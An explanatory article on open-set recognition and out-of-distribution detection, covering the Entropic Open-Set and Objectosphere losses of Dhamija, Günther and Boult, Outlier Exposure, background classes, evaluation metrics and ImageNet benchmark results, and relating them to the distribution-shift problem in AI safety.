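# Manuel Günther's open-set recognition and the problem of out-of-distribution inputs in AI safety

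## What problem do open-set recognition and AI safety research share?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. If a user shows the letter K to a classifier for handwritten digits, it returns a digit, often with a high confidence score, because digits are its only possible outputs. Open-set recognition is the branch of computer vision that tries to fix this by building systems that label inputs from known classes correctly and reject all others. AI safety researchers worried about nearly the same problem in systems that work well under their training conditions but fail under new ones without any sign of failure. Much of their work on this problem is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

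The trouble starts in the last step of the network's arithmetic. For each class c the network computes a raw score, the logit l_c, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

S_c = exp(l_c) / (exp(l_0) + exp(l_1) + … + exp(l_9))

If one logit is 5 and the other nine are 0, the largest softmax value is about 0.94. Subtracting 10 from every logit means the network responds weakly to all ten digits, but the largest value is still 0.94 because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The network can therefore confidently classify a K as a 4 even if the K doesn't look much like a 4, as long as it looks more like a 4 than like the other digits.

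In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and fed it characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The network gave most of the characters a high softmax score for some digit. A cut-off on the score helped little, because once it was strict enough to let through only 1 in 100 Devanagari characters, the network correctly accepted fewer than 8 in 100 digits.

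Better networks have not eliminated the problem. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested a classifier built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, on photographs of birds. The classifier wrongly accepted 16.3% of the birds from species outside its list, and 44.2% of those to which it had given a confidence of at least 0.9.

### Manuel Günther's route to the problem

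Günther came to unknown inputs through face recognition, the subject of his doctoral thesis in Germany. Unknown inputs are common in that field. A camera that checks passers-by against a watchlist sees mostly people who are not on it, and every false match wrongly identifies an innocent person as someone on the list. From 2015 to 2018 he worked under Terrance Boult at the Vision and Security Technology Lab of the University of Colorado Colorado Springs. Boult and Abhijit Bendale published OpenMax, an early method for adding an "unknown" answer to a network after training, in 2016. Günther's page from those years, *Manuel Günther*, mentions an open-set face recognition challenge that he and his colleagues ran in 2017. A year later, he, Boult and Akshay Raj Dhamija published their paper on agnostophobia, or fear of the unknown.

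Günther became an assistant professor at the University of Zurich in July 2020. The university's *(not so) Short Biography* of him gives June 2026 as the latest date for his departure. His joint papers with Boult in its *List of Publications* run from 2016 to 2025. None of their titles mentions AI safety, so the papers' connection to that field is in their technical content.

### The same fault as a safety problem

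*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems concerning accidents, one of which is how systems behave in conditions that differ from their training data. Its running example is a cleaning robot. Harsh chemicals that worked well on factory floors would do damage in an office, and the robot may try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen one. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had also found in their own work that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings transcribed noisy speech very poorly, yet often with high confidence.

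Amodei and colleagues formalize the problem as one in which a developer trains a model on one distribution, p0, and deploys it on a possibly different one, p*. The developer has many labelled examples from p0 but few or none from p*. The model should often perform well on p*, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or request human help. A model that does neither fails silently. For example, a diagnostic classifier might give a wrong answer with such high confidence that nobody passes the case to a doctor.

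Besides a detector, they hoped for "statistical assurances about how often" such failures would happen, which are much harder to provide. Any assurance about p* requires an assumption that relates p* to p0. One candidate is the covariate shift assumption, p0(y|x) = p*(y|x), under which the frequency of inputs x may change but the right answer y for a given input stays the same. A developer who accepts this assumption can estimate the error rate on p* by weighting each training example by p*(x)/p0(x).

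Amodei and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this approach. First, the weights vary enormously unless the two distributions are close. Second, nobody can test the assumption without labels from p*, so a false assumption leads to another silent failure. The letter K is an extreme case of the first weakness, because images of it have practically zero probability under p0 and reweighting the digits cannot produce one.

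Amodei and colleagues also suggested training on several distributions at once, in the hope that a model that handles all of them will handle a new one. Two methods from late 2018, the Entropic Open-Set loss of Dhamija, Günther and Boult and the Outlier Exposure of Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich, rest on a similar hope. Both train a model on some examples of what to reject and rely on it learning to reject others. Amodei and colleagues thought that even a model with such varied training would still need to detect inputs its training had not covered. They also asked what a system should do after detecting one, which a rejection rate does not measure. The natural answer is to ask a human, but in an emergency there may be no time.

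### The softmax baseline

Hendrycks had worked on the second demand before Outlier Exposure. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, cited Amodei and colleagues on silent failure and proposed about the simplest detector one could build:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way, with no changes for the sake of detection.
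2. For each new input, compute the softmax values and keep only the largest, the maximum softmax probability (MSP).
3. Accept the classifier's answer if the MSP lies above a chosen threshold, and flag the input if it lies below.

They evaluated the detector with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen out-of-distribution one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

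The detector worked better than the behaviour of softmax would suggest. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it distinguished the test photographs from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. With a digit classifier, its AUROC was 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets, but only 85% against notMNIST, a collection of letters in printed typefaces. The classifier's average confidence on notMNIST was 92%.

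The last two numbers are consistent. The classifier was very sure about the letters but usually even surer about real digits, so ranking the inputs by score helped tell them apart even though the raw score did not. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against treating a softmax probability as a direct measure of confidence. Their digit classifier gave its predictions an average probability of 91% on random noise and 86% on digits it misread. A maximum softmax probability of 0.9 therefore has no fixed meaning, and anyone deploying the detector has to use data to set a threshold.

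The baseline also weakens as the new inputs come closer to the training data. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, it barely separated that text from weblogs, with an AUROC of 61%. Hendrycks and Gimpel marked the weblogs as atypically close to the training distribution. The confident mistakes about birds in 2026 also involve inputs close to the training data.

### Known classes, negatives and unknowns

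The baseline needs no examples of what to reject. Dhamija and colleagues did train on such examples, and so they had to separate the foreign classes a network has met from those it has not. They start from an infinite set of all classes, Y, and divide it as follows:

- The *known classes*, C, are those the network should identify, such as the ten digits.
- The *negatives*, B, are training examples from outside C. Dhamija and colleagues call their classes "known unknown", "background" or "garbage" classes. In the digit experiment they were handwritten Latin letters.
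- The *unknowns*, A, come from all the remaining classes, the "unknown unknown" classes of the 2018 paper. The network sees none of them before testing or deployment. In the digit experiment, Devanagari characters played this part.

Whether a class is a negative or an unknown depends only on the training set. A developer can turn any unknown into a negative by collecting examples of it, but infinitely many unknowns will remain, and the negatives will still be only a small sample.

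### A new class or a familiar one in fog

New classes are only one way for p* to differ from p0. Researchers call their appearance *semantic shift*, as when a self-driving car encounters an animal that its classifier has no label for. In *covariate shift*, the class is familiar and the correct label is unchanged, but the image looks different from the training data, as when the car encounters a pedestrian in thick fog.

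The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines both problems under other names. In "open-set label shift", a class has zero probability in training but a positive probability in deployment, while the known classes look the same as before. The survey's example is a classifier of cats and dogs that meets a monkey. In "individual selection bias", its counterpart of covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. This happens when a classifier learns chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings.

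The distinction limits what open-set recognition can offer to safety. By definition, an open-set classifier should label the pedestrian in fog as a pedestrian. If it outputs "lamp post" because of the fog, the second demand of Amodei and colleagues requires a warning. The classifier's score may happen to drop in fog, but training a network to reject new classes is not aimed at producing that warning. Open-set rejection addresses errors caused by new classes, while a large share of the errors that worried Amodei and colleagues, including those on noisy speech, involve familiar classes.

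OOD detection covers more kinds of input than open-set recognition does, sometimes too many. In one test, Hendrycks and Gimpel held out 5 of 20 newsgroup subjects, which is semantic shift. In another, they trained a classifier to sort amateur film reviews into positive and negative, and counted snippets by professional critics as out-of-distribution. Those labels also fit professional reviews, so the test counts a detector as correct for flagging one even when the classifier would have labeled it correctly.

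Liu and colleagues list open-set label shift as one of six causes of distribution shift and connect it to one safety topic, measuring a model's uncertainty. Their example is a car that detects a realistic human figure on an advertising board and should register uncertainty. They connect alignment, the effort to make systems pursue the goals people intend, to a different cause, features that correlate with the right answer in training but not afterwards. So even a survey written to bring the two fields together gives open-set recognition a fairly narrow place in safety.

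### Counting the errors

A small made-up example shows how the two fields keep score. A digit classifier receives six digits and four letters:

| Input | Network's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.97 |
| letter O | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.85 |
| letter B | 8 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.70 |
| letter K | 4 | 0.50 |
| smudged 5 | 5 | 0.45 |
| letter W | 3 | 0.30 |

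With a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts the top five answers. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) distinguishes three types of error, all of which occur here. The O is a false acceptance, the 1 that the network classified as a 7 is a misidentification, and the 8 and the smudged 5 are false rejections.

Dhamija and colleagues measure such a system with two rates. The *correct classification rate* (CCR) is the share of known-class inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly, here 3 of 6. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of foreign inputs that it accepts as some known class, here 1 of 4. They count both negatives and unknowns as foreign in their text, but only unknowns in their formula. This matters because the network's training includes negatives.

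Moving the threshold changes both rates:

| Threshold | CCR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 2/6 | 0/4 |
| 0.80 | 3/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | 4/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.40 | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 5/6 | 4/4 |

The *Open-Set Classification Rate* (OSCR) curve plots CCR against FPR for every threshold. Dhamija and colleagues adapted it from a curve used in open-set face recognition. With no threshold, the CCR equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The curve doesn't distinguish misidentifications from false rejections, since both lower the CCR. The difference can matter a lot for safety, because a person can check a rejected 8, but a 1 misidentified as a 7 is accepted without review.

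The AUROC compares every digit with every letter. The digit scores higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. If the network had classified the 1 correctly with the same score, the CCR at a threshold of 0.8 would rise to 4/6, but the AUROC would not change because it does not use class labels. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. The AUROC also depends on what the tester counts as out-of-distribution. Counting the smudged 5 that way, as the film review test did with professional critics, raises the AUROC to 21/25, or 0.84, though the network and its scores are the same.

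The two literatures use "false positive" in opposite senses. Dhamija and colleagues treat a known class as the positive, so the O is the false positive. The Outlier Exposure paper treats the outlier as the positive, so its false positives are genuine digits that the detector flags (the 8 and the smudged 5, or 2 of 6). Hendrycks and Gimpel computed some of their results both ways, which changes the error rates but not the AUROC. Here, FPR always means the share of negative or unknown inputs that a system accepts as known, and *false-alarm rate* means the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags.

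## How does training on background classes work, and how does it differ from Outlier Exposure?

The simplest way to use negatives is to give the network one extra output and label every negative with it. A digit classifier then has eleven outputs, ten for the digits and one background class for everything else, and is trained in the usual way. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, trace the idea to 1990 work on handwritten characters. Object detectors later adopted it widely because most of any photograph is background.

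Dhamija and colleagues agreed that a background class helps, but objected that it forces the features of all negatives into one region. Just before the logits, the network computes a vector of deep features, F(x), and each logit is the product of this vector with a set of weights, l_c = W_c · F(x). The background logit exceeds the logit for digit c when (W_background − W_c) · F(x) > 0, which holds in one half of feature space. It has to exceed all ten digit logits at once, so training pushes every negative into the wedge where those ten halves overlap. The letters A and W have little in common except that neither is a digit, yet their features have to end up in the same wedge, and nothing in the training ensures that an unknown character's features will too.

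A made-up example shows how this can fail. Suppose a network gives a negative sample logits of 4, 1 and 0 for its three known classes and 10 for the background class. Softmax gives the background class 0.997, so the training loss is almost zero, even though the network still responds strongly to the first class. If an unknown input then produces the same three logits but a background logit of 0, the first class gets a softmax value of 0.92, and the system accepts the input.

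### The Entropic Open-Set loss

The alternative that Dhamija and colleagues proposed has no extra output. It changes what the network should answer when it sees a negative: every known class should get the same softmax value. With C known classes, the Entropic Open-Set loss for a training example x is

J_E(x) = −log S_c(x), if x belongs to known class c

J_E(x) = −(1/C) · [log S_1(x) + … + log S_C(x)], if x is a negative

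The first line is the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. The second is lowest when all the softmax values equal 1/C. Equal values also maximize entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, hence the name.

Take the negative with logits (4, 1, 0) again, this time without a background output. Its softmax values are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms, about 2.40, while the lowest possible value is ln 3, or about 1.10. The gradient shows how training reduces the difference. For each logit it is

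∂J_E/∂l_c = S_c − 1/C

which gives 0.603, −0.287 and −0.316. Training therefore lowers the first logit and raises the other two. If the logits themselves moved by one full gradient step, they would become about 3.40, 1.29 and 0.32, and the largest softmax value would fall from 0.94 to 0.86. The changes stop only when all three values are equal. A network with this loss can't leave the strong response to the first class in place and drown it out with a background logit.

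This method differs from the softmax baseline only in training. The trained network still has no output for "none of these", and it rejects inputs the same way the baseline does.

### Feature magnitude and the Objectosphere loss

Dhamija and colleagues had noticed that an ordinary network already responds more weakly to unknowns. In their digit network, the deep features of digits had an average length, or magnitude, of about 95, against 32 for unknowns. Softmax discards much of this information because it depends only on the differences between logits. The Objectosphere loss uses it by adding a second term to the Entropic Open-Set loss:

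J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ · max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)², if x belongs to a known class

J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ · ‖F(x)‖², if x is a negative

Here ‖F(x)‖ is the feature magnitude, ξ is the smallest magnitude the developer wants for known classes, and λ is the weight of the new term. With ξ = 50, the penalty is 100λ for a digit with magnitude 40 and zero for a digit with magnitude 60. A negative with magnitude 3 gets a penalty of 9λ, and the penalty for negatives is zero only when their magnitude is zero. After training, the developer can also multiply each softmax value by the feature magnitude and apply the threshold to the product. This variant is called scaled Objectosphere.

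The two extra settings need tuning. For this, Dhamija and colleagues suggest training on half of the negative classes and testing on the other half, which simulates encountering unknowns but takes more computation.

They also proved two theorems about networks whose logit layer has no bias terms (constants added to the logits). Under Theorem 1, the Entropic Open-Set loss of a negative is at its minimum when F(x) = 0, because all the logits are then zero and all the softmax values are equal. With bias terms, the logits would equal the biases, which usually differ from one another. Under Theorem 2, F(x) = 0 is the only minimum of the Objectosphere loss for a negative, because zero features minimise both parts of the loss, and any other feature vector has a positive length, which raises the second part.

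Theorem 2 adds most when the features have many dimensions. Requiring ten logits to be equal puts nine linear conditions on F(x). With 1,024 features, this leaves at least 1,015 dimensions in which the feature vector can be long while the softmax values stay equal. With two features, normally only the zero vector satisfies the conditions. The digit network had two features, and there the Entropic Open-Set loss sometimes did as well as the Objectosphere loss or better, depending on the random starting weights. Dhamija and colleagues also suspected that the narrow feature space was the reason.

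Both theorems describe where the loss is lowest for a training negative. They don't show that training will reach that minimum, and they don't apply to unknowns, which never enter the loss. An unknown gets features of small magnitude only if the network happens to process it much as it processes the negatives. This mostly happened in the digit experiment. With the Entropic Open-Set loss, the average feature magnitude for unknowns fell from 32 to 1.5, and their average entropy rose from 0.32 to 1.98, out of a maximum of ln 10 (about 2.30).

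### The same loss a month later

Dhamija and colleagues posted their paper in November 2018. In December, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training a detector on a large auxiliary collection of outliers. The general recipe adds a second loss for the outliers to whatever loss the model already has:

average loss on the training data + λ · average outlier loss on the auxiliary data

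The outlier loss depends on the detector. For a classifier that uses the maximum softmax probability, it is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the softmax values, −(1/C) · [log S_1(x) + … + log S_C(x)]. The Entropic Open-Set loss applies the same expression to negatives.

The Entropic Open-Set loss and Outlier Exposure differ only in how they weight the negatives. The Entropic Open-Set loss counts each negative as much as each known example, so if the training set has twice as many letters (the negatives) as digits (the known classes), the letters get twice as much total weight. Outlier Exposure averages over the two sets separately, and the developer chooses λ, the weight on the outlier average.

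The expression is older than both papers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, had already added a term to the classifier's loss that they called the confidence loss. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the uniform distribution U and the softmax values S. The connection takes one line:

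−(1/C) · [log S_1 + … + log S_C] = ln C + KL(U ‖ S)

Since ln C is a constant, the two sides have the same gradient. In the example above, 2.40 is the sum of ln C (1.10) and a divergence of 1.30, and training can reduce only the divergence.

Hendrycks and colleagues credit Lee and colleagues for the loss, but Dhamija and colleagues do not cite Lee's paper. The older paper is therefore a documented source for Outlier Exposure but, as far as the citations show, only a precedent for the Entropic Open-Set loss. The Hendrycks and Dhamija papers, both from late 2018, do not cite each other either. None of the three published reviews of the Dhamija paper mentions Lee or Hendrycks. One reviewer praised its thorough literature review, and another warned that they were not an expert in the area and might have missed related work. A 2024 paper by Bisgin and colleagues, who include Günther, cites two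 other papers by Hendrycks but neither Outlier Exposure nor the confidence loss.

Lee and colleagues were closer to AI safety from the start. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to explain why overconfident networks are dangerous, and called the task out-of-distribution detection. This difference in terms is probably part of why two groups published the same formula without noticing.

### What the two groups did differently

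Dhamija and colleagues chose their negatives by hand, using Latin letters as negatives for digits. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, a related set whose hundred classes are sorted into broader groups. Half of the groups served as negatives and the other half as unknowns. Hendrycks and colleagues instead wanted a collection so large and varied that nobody would need to guess which outliers might turn up. For small photographs, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a set scraped from the web. Its creators later withdrew it after other researchers found offensive images in it (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022, *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

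Outlier Exposure is easier to add to a finished classifier than a background class is. It can fine-tune an existing classifier or include the outliers from the start of training, and the change is small because the outputs stay the same. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a 2026 comparison of detectors for plant diseases, tested both designs on a classifier with five known classes. It reports that adding a new output for the background class disrupts the features of a fine-tuned model, so the researchers trained the background-class version starting from general pretrained weights instead.

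Outlier Exposure has no counterpart to the Objectosphere term for feature magnitude, but it applies to more kinds of models because it does not require a classifier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports results for it on language models and on density estimators, which assign a probability to each input and have no classes.

The two groups also used different metrics. Dhamija and colleagues reported the correct classification rate at very low false positive rates, because a system that receives many unknown inputs would make too many errors if it accepted even 1 in 100 of them. Hendrycks and colleagues relied largely on the AUROC, so readers can't rank the methods by comparing the numbers in the two papers.

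### The first results

The table gives the CCR that Dhamija and colleagues measured at an FPR of 0.001. The first two columns come from the digit network with letters as negatives, and the other two from the CIFAR-10 network. SVHN is a set of street-level photos of house numbers.

| Training | Devanagari | notMNIST | SVHN | Held-out CIFAR-100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
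| Background class | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Entropic Open-Set | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Objectosphere | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Scaled Objectosphere | – | – | 0.39 | 0.26 |

On digits, the new losses did far better than a background class. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.001, the plain network accepted no digits correctly, while the Objectosphere network accepted 91% correctly. The test is strict, but it rests on few errors, because this FPR means about ten mistakes among the 10,032 Devanagari characters.

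The results on photographs were much less encouraging. With SVHN as the unknown set, the Entropic Open-Set loss did worse than plain softmax at all four thresholds that Dhamija and colleagues reported. A background class did slightly better than plain softmax. The scaled Objectosphere variant came first at every threshold, so the feature magnitudes made the difference here. This would be expected if a network with many features can satisfy the Entropic Open-Set loss without reducing their magnitude. On the held-out CIFAR-100 groups, the Entropic Open-Set loss did only slightly better than the background class at an FPR of 0.001 and worse at 0.1. Even the best method correctly accepted only about a quarter of the known photographs at an FPR of 0.001.

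Outlier Exposure raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's mean AUROC, the measure it used, from 89.3% to 97.8% over several sets of unseen outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a reject class, their name for a background class, and found that it worked less well than the uniform target. Both groups therefore reached the same conclusion about the background class in 2018.

### The background class reconsidered

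Later work makes that verdict look too harsh. Bitterwolf and colleagues calculated what each method would output if it had unlimited data and fitted it perfectly. Let q be the probability that an input comes from the known classes rather than the negatives, and let m be the highest class probability if it does. The methods then rank inputs by these scores:

- a background class, with rejection based on the background output: q
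- a background class, with rejection based on the largest known-class output: q · m
- Outlier Exposure: q · m + (1 − q)/C

These scores usually agree, but they can differ. Suppose there are ten classes, and one input has q = 0.9 and m = 0.5 while another has q = 0.55 and m = 0.8. The background output clearly favours the first input, and the largest known-class output favours it narrowly, by 0.45 to 0.44. The Outlier Exposure score favours the second, by 0.485 to 0.46, because it gives more weight to how sure the classifier is about the class.

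Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all the versions with the same architecture, schedule and negative images, which came from the OpenImages photograph dataset. They set each threshold so that the system accepted 95% of known images. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, the mean false-positive rate over seven unseen sets was 53.0% for a plain classifier and 15.2% for Outlier Exposure. For the classifier with a background class, it was 18.8% when they used the background output and 16.5% when they used the largest known-class output. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the background output had the lowest rate of these methods, at 31.1%, compared with 35.0% for Outlier Exposure.

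So pushing all negatives into one region need not do much harm, at least with a large and varied set of negatives and at this fairly loose threshold. The experiment did not test the strict settings that Dhamija and colleagues cared about, or their magnitude term. But it shows that much of an apparent difference between losses can come from other training choices. Bisgin and colleagues later judged the background class inferior to the Entropic Open-Set loss on larger photographs, but they had reduced the weight of negatives only for the background class, a difference they acknowledged.

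### Which negatives to collect

Since the losses are so similar, the choice of negatives may matter more than the choice of loss. In Dhamija and colleagues' digit experiment, training with letters as negatives also protected the network against CIFAR photographs, but training with CIFAR photographs gave it no protection against letters. Letters have strokes and shapes much like those of digits, so the network has to learn fine distinctions to reject them, whereas it can reject photographs without learning anything about strokes.

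Lee and colleagues had seen much the same in a toy problem with two clusters of points on a plane. When they scattered 100 negatives over a 100-by-100 square, the classifier remained overconfident near the clusters. When they placed 100 negatives in a 40-by-40 square around the clusters, it was confident only where it had labelled data. They concluded that negatives near the edge of the known classes are the most useful, and trained a second network to generate them.

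Their results on real images also depended on which dataset supplied the negatives. With house numbers as the known classes, training on CIFAR-10 photographs as negatives raised the AUROC against unseen photographs of scenes from 62% to 100%. When they swapped the two sets, the classifier learned to reject house numbers almost perfectly, but its AUROC against the same scenes fell from 41% to 35%, which is worse than guessing.

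Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the auxiliary set should contain many kinds of real data rather than synthetic noise. Lee and colleagues had also found real images more useful than noise. This advice is compatible with choosing negatives close to the known classes, but a huge scraped set may contain few examples near any particular boundary. In the Outlier Exposure experiments, the gains nearly vanished when the test outliers resembled the known classes, as with CIFAR-10 images shown to a CIFAR-100 classifier, or new types of scene shown to a scene classifier. For the CIFAR pair, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that FPR rose from 81% without exposure to 85% with it.

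Training on negatives that resemble the known classes doesn't always help either. The CIFAR-10 network that did worse than plain softmax on house numbers had trained on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look far more like its known classes than house numbers do. Going by the digit experiment, it should have rejected the house numbers easily.

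## How well do these networks reject classes they have never seen?

The experiments of 2018 used small pictures and few known classes, and many of their unknowns came from other datasets. A network can reject a picture from another dataset because of its style or resolution without having learned anything about its class. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2023), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, removed this shortcut by taking known classes, negatives and unknowns all from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They used WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, to design three tests in which the unknowns look more and more like the known classes:

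| Protocol | Known classes | Negatives | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 classes of dogs | 67 classes of other four-legged animals | 166 classes of non-animals |
| 2 | 30 classes of hunting dogs | 31 other classes of hunting dogs | 55 classes of other four-legged animals |
| 3 | 151 classes of animals, plants and objects | 97 classes from the same groups | 164 classes from the same groups |

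The test images include new photographs of the negative classes as well as photographs of the unknown ones. Researchers can therefore measure separately how well a network rejects classes it was trained to reject and how well it rejects classes it has never seen.

Bisgin and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each protocol in three ways: on the known classes alone ("plain" training), with a background class, and with the Entropic Open-Set loss. They then combined each network with five ways of scoring an input:

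- The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel.
- The *maximum logit* is the largest logit, used directly without softmax.
- *OpenMax* averages the deep features of each known class, models how far the class's most distant training examples lie from that average, and computes an extra logit for "unknown".
- The *Extreme Value Machine* models the distances between training examples of different classes.
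- *PROSER* fine-tunes the network on artificial negatives, which it makes by mixing the internal features of two known classes.

### The gap between negatives and unknowns

With MSP scoring and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1, the networks reached these correct classification rates (CCR):

| Protocol | Negatives, plain | Negatives, Entropic Open-Set | Unknowns, plain | Unknowns, Entropic Open-Set |
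|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The plain networks did worse on the negatives than on the unknowns in every protocol, so the negatives were not easy to reject. After training on the negatives, the networks did better on them than on the unknowns. Protocol 1 was the only one in which most of what the networks learned about the negatives carried over to the unknowns, with a CCR of 0.67, close to the network's ordinary accuracy of 0.68. Even in that protocol, the benefit for unknowns was smaller at a stricter threshold. At an FPR of 0.01, the CCR rose from 0.19 to 0.60 on negatives but only from 0.32 to 0.41 on unknowns.

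Bisgin and colleagues concluded that when unknowns resemble known classes, none of the techniques gave a reasonable improvement over thresholding softmax scores. This fairly describes the protocol 3 results at an FPR of 0.1 but is a little too harsh at 0.01. The plain network gave more than 1% of the unknowns a softmax score indistinguishable from 1, so no threshold could bring its FPR down to 0.01. The Entropic Open-Set network could reach that rate, with a CCR of 0.29. Part of the plain network's problem was numerical, since using its logits, which have no upper limit, instead of softmax scores gave a CCR of 0.21. Training with negatives therefore gained about eight points over the plain network's logits.

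Changing the score sometimes helped more than changing the training. In protocol 1, the maximum logit raised the plain network's CCR on unknowns at an FPR of 0.01 from 0.32 to 0.50, without any training on negatives. OpenMax reached 0.55 on the plain network and 0.59, the best result at that FPR, on the Entropic Open-Set network. In protocol 2, the plain network with the maximum logit beat the Entropic Open-Set network with either MSP or the maximum logit at every FPR that Bisgin and colleagues list. In protocol 3, neither the maximum logit nor OpenMax clearly improved on MSP.

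These results come from one architecture, and the weight of the negatives in the loss was not tuned. Palechor and colleagues had found the same gap in their smaller comparison and thought more tuning might help. Based on protocols 2 and 3, however, they judged that the background class and the Entropic Open-Set loss were "not ready to be employed in the real world".

### Outlier Exposure on larger images

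Outlier Exposure uses a much bigger and more varied set of negatives, which might close the gap. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested it on small and large images in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and maximum-logit scoring, Outlier Exposure raised the mean AUROC over six sets of outliers from 94.4% to 98.6%, which leaves little room for improvement.

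The larger test drew its outliers from Places, a collection of scene photographs, and YFCC15M, a large collection of Flickr photographs. The table shows the AUROC with maximum-logit scoring. Where it gives two numbers, the first is for unknown classes that are easy to tell from the known ones, and the second is for those that are hard to tell from them.

| Test | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure, Places | Outlier Exposure, YFCC15M |
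|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| New bird species | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
| New car models | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| New aircraft models | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |
| Known classes, corrupted photographs | 67.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Known classes, artistic renditions | 86.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Average | 82.7 | 78.9 | 71.5 |

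The last two tests involve covariate shift, not new classes. Even without them, Outlier Exposure lowers the average from 84.1% to 80.8% with Places and to 71.1% with YFCC15M. The drop is largest for birds, cars and aircraft, where the unknowns differ from the known classes in small details that a network is unlikely to learn from scenes and random photographs. Places helped slightly on new ImageNet classes.

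Wang and colleagues attribute Outlier Exposure's strong results on CIFAR-10 to overlap between the auxiliary outliers it trained on and the test outliers. They used the network's features to find each test outlier's nearest neighbours among all the training images. The neighbours came from the auxiliary outliers in the small-image tests, but often did not in the large-image tests. They also found that detection got worse as the average distance between a test set and the auxiliary set grew.

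Those two findings are correlations, but a third experiment changed the outliers directly. When Wang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with YFCC15M instead of the usual 300,000 random images, the classifier did not match the original result. The explanation also fits the ImageNet protocols, where training with negatives helped most when the test used new photographs of the negative classes, a case of complete overlap.

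Scores that depend on feature magnitude held up better across the two scales. Wang and colleagues favoured the maximum logit and the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number without normalising them. Both scores rely on networks responding more weakly to unfamiliar inputs, which Dhamija and colleagues observed in 2018 and built into the Objectosphere loss. Wang and colleagues did not test that loss, so their results support the observation behind it but not the training method. At ImageNet scale with ordinary training, the maximum logit beat MSP by 2.4 points on covariate shift, but the two were practically level (80.74% and 80.68%) on new classes, which are what open-set recognition needs to detect.

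### Is a good classifier enough?

If negatives help so little with hard unknowns, a developer may do better to improve ordinary accuracy. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argue for this in *Open-Set Recognition*. Across three training methods and the standard small benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC against unknown ones. On ImageNet, across a wide range of architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for hard unknowns and 0.63 for easy ones.

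Vaze and colleagues then improved the classifier without any special open-set training. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, longer training, more varied image distortions and softened labels raised the AUROC of MSP from 57.7% to 82.7%. Switching to the maximum logit raised it to 83.0%. A leading specialised method reached 82.5% with the same improvements. Many earlier gains may therefore have come from better training in general. Vaze and colleagues concluded only that they had insufficient evidence to reject the idea that a good classifier is all one needs. They compared only methods without extra training data, so their experiments do not show whether negatives help.

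Their work supports grading tests by how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones, as the ImageNet protocols do. Harder unknown classes lowered the AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes lowered it by only about 0.6 points.

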